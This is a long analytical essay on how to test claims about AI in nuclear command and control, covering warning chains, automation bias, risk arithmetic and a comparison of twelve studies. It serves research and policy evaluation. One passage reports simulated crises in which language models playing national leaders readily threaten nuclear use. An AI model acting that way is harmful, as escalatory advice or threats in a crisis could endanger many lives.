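# The evidence for claims about AI in nuclear and military decision-making

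## Nuclear command, military AI and the kinds of evidence

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the people, procedures, sensors and links through which a state detects an attack, decides on nuclear use and sends orders. Every nuclear-armed state has some version of it, and the American one is the best documented. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, cites an estimate that the American version has 250 separate ground, space and airborne systems. *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) explains that together they have to meet two competing demands, that a launch always happens when the president orders it and never happens otherwise.

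Much of this equipment dates from the Cold War, and the United States is now replacing it. The Congressional Budget Office put the cost of sustaining and modernising NC3 at $154 billion for 2025 to 2034. Governments that replace such equipment have to decide how much artificial intelligence to build into it, and people have long argued about what would happen as a result of doing so.

### Three kinds of software

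Nuclear warning has used computers from the start. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a history and assessment of American NC3, describes the SAGE air defence network of the 1950s, whose computers processed radar data, and the satellites of the 1970s that detected missile plumes by their infrared signature. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (2025) treats automation and AI as decades-old parts of nuclear operations. That is fair if "AI" is defined broadly, but it helps to separate three things that the term covers.

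Rule-based automation follows instructions that a programmer wrote, for example to raise an alert when a heat reading passes a set level. A machine-learning classifier sorts cases into categories, such as "missile" and "not a missile". Instead of writing its rules, engineers show it many past examples and adjust a vast number of internal values until it sorts them well. The difference matters when something goes wrong. Lin, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, points out that a person can, at least in principle, trace conventional code from input to output, whereas the values inside an advanced machine-learning system make no sense to a human. A classifier also depends on its examples, and no country has sensor records of a real mass nuclear attack to train one on.

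Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, are also machine learning systems, but engineers train them on enormous amounts of text, and they produce text such as summaries, answers and proposed courses of action. Evidence about one of the three kinds of system is weak evidence about the others. For example, how officers respond to a chatbot's advice has little bearing on whether a radar filter works.

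### One warning, from satellite to submarine

If an adversary launched long-range missiles at the United States, infrared satellites would detect the heat of the rocket engines within minutes, and ground stations would forward the data to three command centres: North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado, Strategic Command (STRATCOM) in Nebraska, and the National Military Command Center at the Pentagon. Rule-based software already does much of the sorting. It generates and ranks alerts when the data cross preset thresholds, according to *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025). A classifier could take over part of this job. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes one that the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024 to filter out false missile tracks using an object's speed,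 shape and altitude.

In the next stage, assessment, teams at NORAD and STRATCOM tell their commanders how confident they are that the attack is real. The main safeguard is called dual phenomenology. It means that the warning should draw on two independent sources that work on different physical principles, normally infrared satellites and ground radar. In *All the King's Weapons*, a study of American launch authority, Knight-Boyle (2025) writes that the second source, radar, detects an attack roughly ten minutes after launch, which is a third of the flight time of a missile from Russia. Public accounts differ slightly on what happens before then. Saltini and colleagues write that an alert requires detection by two independent sensor systems. In Knight-Boyle's account, officials could reach the president within minutes of launch, and the president could order a strike before radar had confirmed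 anything.

AI could help here by merging satellite, radar and intelligence data faster than analysts can. Agahi adds that it could compare a suspicious heat signature with those of earlier launches and recognise a sensor that has begun to malfunction. These are all classification tasks. The usual objection, which Agahi also gives, is that detecting a launch is easier than judging whether it is a threat, because the judgement depends on politics that the software may have no data about. Lin sharpens the objection by pointing out that a training tape loaded into the system by mistake would supply every signal that a real attack would. A program that takes in only sensor data cannot tell the two apart.

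If the warning holds up, officers begin a series of conferences over secure lines, first assessing the data among themselves, then bringing in more senior people and eventually the president. In a massive surprise attack they would probably skip the middle steps. Decision-support systems, software that sorts information or recommends options to a person who then decides, are already used at this stage. Saltini and colleagues list programs that show leaders their options and the likely consequences. Hays imagines a more ambitious use of AI, which would draw on databases and raw intelligence to simulate how an adversary might respond to a given American move. A language model would suit that task better than a classifier would, and the same is true of the simpler task of condensing many reports into a page.

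The president alone decides whether to order a nuclear strike. A separate Congressional Research Service brief on launch authority gives a flight time of around 30 minutes for missiles from Russian territory and perhaps half that for missiles from submarines close to the American coast. After subtracting the time for mechanical and administrative steps, some analysts estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to choose a prepared strike plan, ask STRATCOM for a new one, or wait. Lin observes that no serious proposal exists to hand this choice to a computer, and several nuclear-armed governments have pledged human control, meaning that a person, not a machine, decides on the use of nuclear weapons. AI could still change the options the president chooses from. Knight-Boyle reports that planners can now build a small new option fairly quickly, but that large ones take longer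 than a crisis allows, partly because lawyers must review them. Saltini and colleagues expect tools that keep generating and re-ranking strike options as intelligence comes in.

To send the order, the president gives a code to prove his or her identity. The Pentagon centre turns the order into an encrypted message, reportedly about 150 characters long, and could send it within a minute. Crews check it against codes in their own safes. Submarine missiles would be ready about 15 minutes after that. Simple software already composes the message once a human has decided. Hays sees a use for AI in finding routes around jammed or damaged links, and The War Zone's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* reports that Air Force and Space Force officials hope for the same.

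AI can also affect a nuclear decision without entering this chain. Many NC3 satellites and radios carry conventional traffic as well. Shanahan (2025), a retired Air Force lieutenant general, warns in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that leaders may act on intelligence without knowing that AI helped to produce it. The phrase "AI in nuclear command" can refer to this kind of use or to a harmless one, such as Lin's example of auto-complete in the word processors that nuclear staffs use for their paperwork.

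### What people claim

Most of the debate comes down to six claims.

- AI speeds up warning, planning and attack so much that leaders have less time to decide.
- Officers and leaders are prone to automation bias: they accept a machine's output when other available information should have led them to doubt it.
- AI makes submarines and mobile missile launchers easier to find, and so threatens second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack.
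- States misread one another's signals, because they cannot tell what a rival's AI-driven action was meant to do, or whether anyone meant it.
- A state that automates part of its retaliation makes its threats more credible, since rivals can no longer count on its leader to back down.
- AI gives better warning, with fewer false alarms, and so leaves leaders more time.

Analysts often judge these claims by what they imply for strategic stability, a condition in which nuclear-armed rivals have little incentive to strike first or to build up arms in fear of a first strike. The connection is clearest for second-strike forces. A government that thinks a rival can track its submarines has reason to build more weapons, or in a crisis to fire before it loses them, even if the rival can't actually track them. Shanahan similarly argues that the mere perception that a state is putting AI into its nuclear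 command could be destabilising.

AI outside NC3 can also lead a state to misread signals. Lin's example is an AI with authority to attack satellites that guide conventional weapons. If the victim also uses those satellites for its nuclear forces, it may mistake the strike for the start of a nuclear attack. The result could be escalation (a rise in the intensity or scope of the conflict) that neither government intended.

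The first and last claims can both be true because they concern different parts of the time available for a decision. Missile flight time sets the total. Faster analysis of one's own sensor data leaves more of it for discussion, which is why Hays thinks well-designed AI could allow longer conferences among more people. Faster weapons on the other side, or a habit of responding at machine speed, leave less. Whether officials would use any time saved to deliberate depends on their institutions, and better software would not ensure that they did.

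The opposite of automation bias is algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a machine's output even when it is more reliable than one's own judgement. An officer shows aversion if he dismisses a correct warning from a filter with a better record than his own, and automation bias if he passes on a false warning although the radar screen is empty. Shanahan expects over-trust to be worst under time pressure and stress. This is a plausible prediction, but stress might equally lead experienced people to fall back on their own judgement.

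### Why the evidence is thin

No two nuclear-armed states have fought a nuclear war. The only nuclear attacks, on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945, came when a single country had the weapon. Researchers therefore cannot compare crises that involved AI and ended in nuclear use with crises that ended that way without AI. There have been close calls, such as the Soviet false alarm of 1983, but the well-documented ones are few and involved much older machines.

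Secrecy hides much of the remaining evidence. Hays notes that the Pentagon classifies its rules for certifying NC3 systems, and Lin writes that the public does not know how any specific country uses AI for any specific purpose in nuclear command. Specialists therefore rely on inference, and they reach different conclusions. In July 2025 Saltini and colleagues judged it highly likely that the integration of advanced AI was already under way, based on official statements and AI companies' work with American nuclear laboratories. Two months later Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into NC3. Some of the difference is in wording, since "directly" excludes many uses, but neither side could inspect the systems to check its conclusion.

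Evidence about specific AI models also goes out of date quickly. Saltini and colleagues mention a classified government evaluation of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model that Anthropic has since replaced several times. Shanahan judged the language models of September 2025 too brittle and opaque for nuclear intelligence analysis. A careful experiment can easily take a year or more to design, run and publish, and by then the system it tested is out of date. Findings about how people treat advice from machines probably stay relevant longer.

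### What researchers use instead

Researchers lack direct observations, so they combine several kinds of evidence. Official documents record what governments declare and, through budgets and contracts, some of what they buy. Historical cases show how real officers acted under pressure, though with old equipment. Battlefield reports describe recent AI in actual use, but in conventional war, and they often come from people with an interest in what is reported. In an experiment, researchers assign participants at random to different versions of a task and compare the results. In a wargame, players make decisions in an imagined conflict under set rules, which can show how a group argues its way to a choice. In model tests, researchers place a language model in a simulated crisis and record what it chooses.

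The remaining kind of evidence is expert judgement, which covers questions the other kinds do not. One example is Shanahan's conclusion that the risks of faster decisions and less human involvement probably outweigh the benefits. He also says that no current model or simulation captures the whole of NC3 in a real crisis, and that exercises and wargames are crucial but insufficient.

Three terms from research methods are useful for judging this evidence. Internal validity is the extent to which the factor a study varied caused its result. Suppose that one group of officers receives a missile warning from an AI and another receives it from a human analyst, and the first group believes it more often. If only the AI's warning included a figure of "97 percent confidence", that figure may have caused the difference.

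External validity is the extent to which a result holds for other people, systems and settings, such as a real crisis. A flawlessly designed experiment might still use university students who have never seen a warning display and whose decisions have no real consequences. A NORAD watch officer has trained on that display for months. Any effect found in the students may therefore be larger or smaller than it would be in officers.

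Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. If AI advice doubled the share of players who recommend a nuclear strike, from 10 to 20 percent, a standard significance test with 50 players in each group would detect the increase less than a third of the time. Detecting it 80 percent of the time would require about 200 players in each group, and senior officers with nuclear experience are hard to recruit in such numbers. A small study that finds no effect is therefore weak evidence that there is none.

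## Stating a claim so that evidence could count against it

Even a large, careful study cannot test a claim that makes no specific prediction. Singer (2026), in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, argues that AI is making humans more likely to start a nuclear war through arms racing, miscalculation, and weapons that leave too little time for careful decisions. Singer may well be right, but it is hard to see what evidence would count against the claim. Ten years without a nuclear war could be put down to luck despite a higher risk, and if a war did break out, it might have happened without AI.

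Broad terms make claims about military AI harder to test. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, points out that "military AI" and "deterrence" each cover many different things, so there is no general answer to how one affects the other. Lonergan offers plausible propositions and leaves it to other researchers to put them in measurable form and test them.

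### Seven things to specify

To turn "AI makes nuclear war more likely" into a testable claim, its author has to specify seven things.

1. The system. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, mostly use "autonomous system" to mean rule-based software, which they consider reliable in predictable settings and poor in novel ones. Their conclusions may not hold for a language model.
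2. Its function. Shanahan lists five functions of nuclear command and control: force management, planning, situation monitoring, decision-making and force direction. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), which summarises a roundtable of more than 60 specialists, has eight categories of use. The participants thought that AI in weapons research might carry less risk, and that AI in decision support could carry extreme risk.
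3. The user, including the country. A watch officer and a president will not treat the same advice alike. Lin adds that nobody can assess the risks apart from a state's nuclear posture, meaning its forces, doctrine and command arrangements. A false alarm is less dangerous in a state that plans to absorb an attack before it retaliates.
4. The comparison, which is the same task without AI, done by similar people with the same data and the same time limit.
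5. The outcome, as something that a researcher can count. "Strategic stability" is too broad for this, because the incentive to strike first and the incentive to build up arms can move in opposite directions. A state that hides more missiles because it fears AI tracking adds to an arms race, but it also has less reason to fire early.
6. The mechanism. If automation bias causes the effect, the effect should shrink when officers have to check the raw radar data before they report. If time pressure causes it, it should shrink when they have more time.
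7. The result that would refute the claim, stated before anyone collects the data.

One version of Singer's point about miscalculation might then read as follows. When a machine-learning filter labels satellite detections, trained watch officers with a ten-minute limit will report more false alarms as attacks than equally trained officers who see the same data without the filter, because those with the filter check the radar less often. The claim fails if a study large enough to detect a meaningful difference finds that officers with the filter report no more false alarms as attacks than officers without it.

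This claim is much narrower than what Singer wrote, and refuting it would not count against the argument about arms races. Testing that argument requires a separate claim, perhaps that governments raise their nuclear spending or alert levels after learning of a rival's progress in AI, and do so more than similar governments without such a rival.

### What each side expects to see

*Out of the Loop Again* (2025) compares optimistic and pessimistic arguments about automating nuclear systems. Many authors accept some of each. Horowitz and colleagues, for example, think that automation, used properly, could prevent accidents and give leaders more time, but that automation bias and the need to fight at machine speed could cause unintended escalation. The two sets of arguments still predict different observations on several points.

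| Subject | If AI is destabilising | If AI is stabilising | Where to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Leaders decide sooner and consult fewer people | Leaders take as long or longer and consult more people | Timed records of exercises |
| False alarms | More of them reach commanders | Fewer of them reach commanders | The same sensor data, processed with and without AI |
| Missed attacks | The software discards more real launches | The software discards fewer real launches | Simulated attacks mixed into ordinary data |
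| Trust | Officers pass on machine errors that they would otherwise have caught | Officers catch at least as many errors as before | Errors that researchers plant in the machine's output |
| Second-strike forces | Rivals build more weapons or plan to launch earlier | Rivals leave their forces and plans alone | Deployments and doctrine before and after advances in tracking |
| Automated threats | Rivals prepare to strike first | Rivals back down | Crises and wargames in which rivals know of the automation |

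The bottom two rows depend on what rivals believe. Lonergan cites Edward Geist's argument that AI may help deception more than detection, which would keep submarines and mobile missiles hidden. But a government that wrongly feared its forces could be tracked might still react, so besides testing the tracking software, researchers would need evidence of what officials in that country think it can do. Lonergan expects automating a threat to make it more credible but to undermine reassurance, because a rival may doubt that anyone could call off the attack even if the rival complied.

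Both sides agree that AI can process data faster, so a demonstration of its speed supports neither. They disagree about whether AI saves more time than faster weapons take away. Singer says that hypersonic weapons, which use AI-enabled controls to manoeuvre around sensors, cut the time available for a decision from between 15 and 30 minutes to less than 10.

*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) models how a false alarm could lead the United States or Russia to launch. It assumes that the time officers need to explain a false alarm follows an exponential distribution. If *w* is the time available and *y* is the average time needed, the share of false alarms still unexplained at the deadline is e^(−*w*/*y*). To use invented figures, with ten minutes available and an average of two needed, the share is 0.7 percent. If faster weapons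 cut the time available to five minutes, the share rises to 8 percent. If better software then cuts the average time needed to one minute, it falls back to 0.7 percent. The share depends on the ratio of the two times, so evidence about only one of them cannot show whether AI has raised or lowered that share.

### Why the record of nuclear peace cannot settle it

The most direct test would be to see whether nuclear war becomes more frequent as AI spreads. The arithmetic shows why this is hopeless.

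If the risk of nuclear war between nuclear-armed states is the same every year, *p*, and each year is independent of the others, the chance of *n* years in a row without such a war is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95 percent upper bound on *p* is the value that makes this chance 5 percent, so (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for small *p* the bound is about 3/*n*.

The Soviet Union tested its first nuclear bomb in 1949. By 2026 the world had gone 77 years with at least two nuclear-armed states and no nuclear war between them, although India and Pakistan fought a conventional war in 1999. Dividing 3 by 77 gives an upper bound of about 3.9 percent on the yearly risk of nuclear war. The record is compatible with any risk from almost nothing up to that figure.

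Suppose the true risk is 0.5 percent a year and AI doubles it to 1 percent. The chance of ten quiet years falls only from about 95 percent to about 90 percent, so a quiet decade would be almost no evidence about whether the risk had doubled. Even a war would be weak evidence, because although it would be about twice as likely under the doubled risk, many other things would have changed in those ten years. Bringing the upper bound on the annual risk down to 1 percent would take about 300 quiet years.

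Analysts have tried to learn more from the historical record by studying near misses. Hellman, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, compares each year to a coin toss and argues that a coin that teeters on its edge before landing safely is evidence of danger. He puts the risk of a major nuclear war on the order of 1 percent a year, meaning between about a third of a percent and 3 percent. The approach is reasonable, but it depends on guesses about how close each near miss came. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a Soviet submarine captain reportedly ordered a nuclear torpedo armed. Hellman considers a 25 percent chance of its use not unreasonable, given that one of the two officers involved wanted to use it. Estimates for the crisis as a whole varied widely within the American government. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, put the risk at one in 100, while President Kennedy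 reportedly put the odds of war between one in three and even.

Barrett and colleagues consider only launches caused by mistaken warnings, and estimate a median risk of 0.9 percent a year, with a 90 percent interval from 0.02 to 7 percent. Either range is so wide that we couldn't detect a doubling of the risk due to AI.

The problem is worse for the very low risks that governments might want to guarantee. Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, suggest that states could agree to keep the risk of an accidental nuclear launch below 1 in 10 million a year. By the 3/*n* rule, it would take 30 million years without an accidental launch to confirm that they had done so. Saltini and Pan propose estimating the risk from its parts instead, but concede that countries may find even this infeasible.

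*Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), a National Academies study that Congress required, suggests that narrower questions, such as how reliably a particular detector picks up a given level of radiation, might be more tractable than the overall risk of nuclear war. The question of whether a warning filter mislabels a satellite launch is similarly narrow.

### Breaking the claim into links

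An event tree starts with something going wrong and works forward through each safeguard that could stop it. The risk is the chance that every safeguard fails. Saltini and Pan sketch an event tree that begins when an AI system hallucinates threat data. Backup systems may correct the data, or operators may check it against the original source. If both safeguards fail, the false data goes into strike recommendations.

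The example below applies the same idea to a warning filter. All the numbers are invented.

| Link | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous alerts per year | 2 | 2 |
| Share wrongly assessed as attacks | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Share of those errors that commanders accept | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Share of accepted errors that lead to a launch | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Mistaken launches per year (the product) | 0.00002 | 0.000024 |

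The chain produces a mistaken launch once every 50,000 years on average without AI, and about once every 42,000 years with it. The AI makes fewer than half as many errors, so testing the filter alone would show a clear improvement. But commanders accept three times as large a share of those errors, which raises the overall risk by 20 percent.

A rise in acceptance is plausible. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) cites evidence from aviation, medicine and nuclear settings that experts do less independent checking even when the automation is highly accurate. Experiments are needed to measure how large the rise would be among nuclear commanders.

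The comparison does not depend on the 0.001, which nobody can measure. If AI leaves the number of alerts and the final link unchanged, both cancel, and the ratio of the risk with AI to the risk without it is (0.02 × 0.6) / (0.05 × 0.2) = 1.2. The AI cuts errors by a factor of 2.5, so it raises the risk only if acceptance rises by a larger factor, from 20 percent to above 50 percent. If commanders in a realistic test accepted 30 percent of the machine's errors, the claim would be false for this route to war.

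Barrett and colleagues base some steps of their model on American records from 1977 to 1983, when officers held between 43 and 255 low-level conferences a year to look into possible missile launches. More serious threat assessment conferences occurred twice a year in three of those years and not at all in the other four. The historical count is effectively zero for the last steps, a conference with the president and a decision to launch on a false alarm, so the model uses a probability distribution for events that have not yet happened.

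### What the chain leaves out

Multiplying the probabilities of the links is correct only if each is the probability given that the earlier steps have happened. Using overall averages instead can give a badly wrong result. Suppose the 0.001 chance of launch is an average of zero in calm periods and 0.1 in crises, which take up 1 percent of the time. Suppose also that commanders accept about 20 percent of errors on average, but 80 percent in a crisis. Multiplying the two averages gives 0.0002. The correct figure is 0.01 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.0008, four times as high, because acceptance and launch are both more likely in a crisis. Barrett and colleagues partly address this by modelling calm and crisis periods separately.

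The links can also affect one another. In the model by Barrett and colleagues, cutting the number of false alarms reduces the risk by a smaller proportion, because fewer past alarms provide less evidence that officers will dismiss the next one. Real officers might also take a rare alarm more seriously than a weekly one. If so, by reducing false alarms, the filter would make officers more likely to accept the alarms that still reach them.

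The chain includes false alarms but not missed attacks. *Out of the Loop Again* points out that an early-warning system that misses an incoming attack may make a first strike more likely to succeed. Engineers can always reduce false alarms by making a filter less sensitive, so a low false-alarm rate means little without the rate of missed attacks.

The European Leadership Network (2025) argues that AI's effect on deterrence depends partly on how states perceive it and what countermeasures they take. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, warn that a state worried about its second-strike capability may adopt launch on warning, which means firing before incoming missiles land. Horowitz and colleagues predict that such states will also accept riskier forms of automation. An American advance in submarine tracking could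 therefore raise the acceptance and launch figures in Russia's chain without any change to Russian software, and an analyst who examined only the American chain would miss this effect.

Nuclear war could start in many ways that don't involve a false alert. The National Academies list seven classes of scenario: preventive, preemptive, escalatory, catalytic, accidental, unauthorised and misinformed. The worked example covers only part of the misinformed class. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, distinguish 14 interrelated scenarios, some of which begin with a conventional war. If AI made conventional wars more frequent or faster, the total risk could rise even while the risk from false alarms fell. One panelist at the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable argued that delay itself can calm a crisis, because diplomacy through human channels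 slows both sides down. Measuring that effect would mean studying how crises unfold over days, long before a satellite detects anything.

### Common faults

Authors often leave "AI" undefined. Singer counts the flight controls of hypersonic weapons as AI, while much of the current debate is about language models. The Federation of American Scientists' summary says that AI is already part of NC3. The Federation's *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* specifies that "simpler forms of AI" are in use in areas such as early-warning sensors. A reader could easily take the summary's statement as evidence that chatbots are advising nuclear commanders. It helps to replace "AI" with the name of a particular kind of software and see whether the sentence is still true.

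Claims lack a comparison just as often. Saltini and Pan list hallucination, opacity and vulnerability to cyberattack among the dangers of AI. These are real problems, but people and older computers also make mistakes, and a list of one system's defects does not show that it is worse than another. Their proposed limit on launch risk avoids this problem because it applies to any combination of systems, with or without AI. Optimists make the same mistake when they praise a filter for removing 99 percent of false tracks without saying what percentage the existing software removes.

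The hardest fault to notice is a claim that fits any outcome. Horowitz and colleagues write that many applications of automation could reduce risk if "used properly" and that poor applications could increase it. Unless someone defines proper use in advance, any outcome can be made to fit this claim by judging afterward whether the use was proper. Su and colleagues say that AI accelerates decision-making and also that it may give leaders more time. No evidence could count against these two statements together until someone says when each applies.

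Saltini and Pan warn that operators may trust an AI system too much or distrust it entirely. Almost any behaviour would confirm that warning. A testable version would make predictions that an experiment could contradict, for example that officers over-trust a filter that has never failed in front of them, and that they reject even its correct warnings after seeing one false alarm.

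## Checking what the published literature rests on

Most published work on AI in nuclear command rests mainly on arguments from theory, comparisons with other kinds of automation, and expert opinion, rather than on case studies or documented state practice. The same few historical cases recur, usually as illustrations. Official documents serve mostly as evidence of what governments have promised. In the past few years, researchers have also run experiments using imagined crises.

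Some authors are open about what their claims rest on. *Artificial Intelligence: Implications on Military Decision Making* (2026) draws on doctrine, academic writing and published case studies, and offers no new data. Kim (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and its Convergence with Nuclear Safety, Security and Safeguards*, calls the discussion of AI-driven arms races and nuclear escalation speculative because it lacks concrete evidence. The basis of other works is harder to judge, because a long list of footnotes can make an argument look better supported than it is.

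### Six questions about a study

A short coding sheet makes the differences visible.

1. What is the main claim? The reader should be able to write it as one sentence that somebody could deny.
2. What type of evidence supports it? This means the evidence for the main claim, and not everything in the footnotes.
3. Did the researchers observe a real AI system? Telling the players in a game that their rival has AI does not count.
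4. Was the setting nuclear? An imagined nuclear crisis counts, but the coder should note that it was imagined.
5. Does the claim rest on state practice, cited from primary documents? Budgets, contracts, operating records and first-hand testimony count. A pledge shows only what a government has declared.
6. Could the result have gone against the author? It could if the author used a procedure, such as an experiment, that might have produced the opposite answer.

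A total score on these six checks would be misleading, because a badly run experiment can do well on most of them, and a careful argument can do badly on all of them and still be correct.

### Twelve works compared

Lindsay's *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* argues from economics and military history that war deprives AI of the conditions it needs to work well. Johnson's *GenAI and Synthetic Foresight at the Brink* (2026) uses two invented crises to show how generative AI (software such as language models that produces new text or images) could mislead leaders. NTI (2025), a nuclear security organisation, interviewed 32 experts. For *Emerging technology and nuclear security*, Onderco and Zutt surveyed 85 experts and interviewed 14 decision-makers.

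The other new sources are experiments. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the American think tank CSIS, reports a wargame with 29 players. Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) had language models play the leaders in nuclear crises. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure* gives the number of crises as 21. Payne also cites survey experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) on whether automation makes a nuclear threat more credible.

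This sample illustrates a range of methods, and its share of "yes" answers is not an estimate for the whole field. Some cells are judgement calls. In a full review, two people would code each work separately and report how often they agreed.

| Work | Main claim | Evidence | Real AI observed? | Nuclear setting? | State practice from primary documents? | Could it have gone against the author? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
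| Barrett and colleagues | Mistaken warnings carry a median launch risk of 0.9 percent a year | Probability model | No | Yes | Partly: counts of American warning conferences | Partly: the estimate depends on assumptions |
| Horowitz and colleagues | States with insecure arsenals will accept riskier automation | Theory, past cases, civilian experiments | Older automation only | Partly | Partly: interviews with Soviet officers | No |
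| Lindsay | War denies AI the data and agreed goals it needs | Theory, one past programme | No | Partly: missile defence | Partly: a former adviser's paper | No |
| Lin | States can limit their own AI risks but could not verify a treaty | Argument, past incidents | No | Yes | Pledges only | No |
| Saltini and colleagues | The integration of advanced AI is probably under way | Official statements, companies' work with laboratories | No | Yes | Partly | Partly |
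| NTI | A human in the loop may not be enough | Interviews | No | Yes | No | Partly |
| Federation of American Scientists | AI in decision support could carry extreme risk | Expert roundtable | No | Yes | No | Partly |
| Onderco and Zutt | New technologies raise nuclear risk but may help disarmament | Survey, interviews | No | Yes | No | Yes, as a finding about opinion |
| Johnson | Generative AI can distort judgement in a nuclear crisis | Theory, two invented scenarios | Only to help write the scenarios | Imagined | No | No |
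| CSIS | Knowing a rival's level of AI did not change how players rated nuclear risk | Wargame | No | Imagined | No | Yes |
| Schwartz and Horowitz | Automation may make nuclear threats more credible | Survey experiments | No | Imagined | No | Yes |
| Payne | Language models readily threaten nuclear use but rarely start all-out nuclear war | Simulated crises | Yes | Imagined | No | Yes |

Only Payne observed real AI systems making decisions, and those models played heads of state, a role no government proposes to give them. None of the twelve works presents documentary evidence of how a machine-learning system has performed inside a nuclear command.

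The table also shows a trade-off between realism and testability. The clearest "yes" answers in the last column belong to studies of opinions or imagined crises. The works that draw on real events and official sources are closer to actual nuclear command, but most of them are arguments that no result could have overturned. A study that was both realistic and testable, such as a test of trained warning officers using a real filter, would be very valuable.

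### A count of the wider field

Nobody appears to have published a systematic review of AI in nuclear command. A systematic review searches for studies by fixed rules and reports what it found and left out. The nearest substitute is *Data Science in Military Decision-Making* (2024), a "semi-systematic" review of a much wider subject.

The reviewers searched nine databases and search engines in February 2022 for peer-reviewed articles in English published since 2010. They kept articles whose methods could in theory help military decision-makers, which left 158 from 46 journals. About two-thirds concentrated on the opportunities of data science and one-third on its risks, but the split depended heavily on the type of journal. The focus was on opportunities in 92 percent of the articles in technical journals and on risks in 59 percent of those in social science journals.

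Of the 158 articles, 77 had a military subject, and none of those was a quantitative study of risks. The reviewers say this is because stressing risks typically calls for qualitative methods. I don't find this convincing as a general rule, since some risks, such as false alarms, can be measured as rates. A simpler explanation might be that people who worry about military AI rarely have access to the systems, while those who build them rarely write about these worries.

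The reviewers also suggest that policymakers get too pessimistic a picture if they mainly read social science journals. They did not measure what policymakers read, so this is a guess.

The review excluded books, conference papers and non-scholarly works. Computer scientists publish much of their research at conferences, and think tanks publish much of the nuclear debate, so the review probably missed a lot of work in both areas. The search took place nine months before the release of ChatGPT. The review therefore supports claims about the older literature on military data science, but only indirectly supports claims about nuclear AI today.

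In February 2025, Lin tried a quicker method, asking the Perplexity chatbot for works since 2022 on AI and nuclear weapons. It returned several hundred hits. After he set aside works by military authors and articles on arms control, the prevailing view of AI in nuclear systems was negative. This is useful as a rough impression of opinion, but a chatbot search is hard to repeat, and counting worried authors doesn't show how many studies found evidence to justify the worry.

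### Following one claim to its source

Authors often write that people defer to machines, and that keeping a human in the loop therefore protects less than it appears to. Lin writes that humans "often exhibit undue deference" to a computer's conclusions. Johnson describes automation bias as especially pronounced under the stress and time pressure of a nuclear crisis. To find out what such a claim rests on, a reader can follow the footnotes and check at each step whether the cited work supports the sentence that cites it and whether the wording has become stronger.

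Horowitz and colleagues are a good place to start because they cite their evidence in detail. They warn that people who run nuclear warning systems could defer to the machine in a crisis instead of using their own judgement. Their footnotes lead to two bodies of evidence.

One source is a set of flight-simulator experiments, cited from a 1999 article by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick and a 2004 paper by Cummings. Participants had an automated flight aid that was very reliable but not perfect. They tended to miss problems the aid did not flag, and to follow the aid even when their training suggested the plane was in danger.

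The other is a series of reports by John Hawley, including one for the Army Research Laboratory, on the Patriot air defence system. Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, at the start of the Iraq War. The crews had the final say over firing, but they trusted incorrect signals from their automated radar. Army investigators found a culture of "trusting the system without question". Horowitz and colleagues add in a footnote that crews now train on such situations to avoid the problem. Authors who repeat the story tend to leave out that detail, although it suggests that training can reduce the bias.

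Neither body of evidence comes from a nuclear setting. The one nuclear case that Horowitz and colleagues discuss at this point, the Soviet false alarm of 1983, supports the opposite conclusion. The warning system reported an American missile attack with its highest level of confidence. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, put the odds of a real attack at about even and reported a malfunction.

The details also change when the story is retold. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) cites the Patriot in a discussion of false-positive launch decisions and refers to "several" aircraft, when there were two. It does acknowledge that the system was conventional.

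The 2019 paper by Horowitz and colleagues also cites evidence that people can trust algorithms too little. In experiments by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, people preferred human forecasters even after seeing an algorithm do better, and after a mistake they lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person. An author who cites only the flight simulator evidence from the 2019 paper omits these findings.

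There is solid evidence that trained people sometimes follow a faulty machine when they have reason to doubt it, but this is narrower than the claim as it is usually worded. Nobody knows how often a nuclear warning officer would do so. Johnson's stronger claim, that nuclear crises make the effect worse, is a reasonable guess, but nobody has measured the effect in a nuclear crisis.

### The dispute over speculative methods

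CSIS complains that researchers had examined claims about AI and instability only through literature reviews, alternative scenarios and illustrative wargames. It uses "illustrative" for games that give players a new perspective but are not designed to evaluate a strategy. It concludes that the hypotheses about risk and escalation "have not been tested". It also complains that authors discount the possibility that better information calms a crisis.

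CSIS ran its own experiment in response, and other experiments have followed, so the first complaint is now less true. Payne similarly says that earlier work on how AI systems would reason in a crisis had to be theoretical, because there was no data on what such systems choose.

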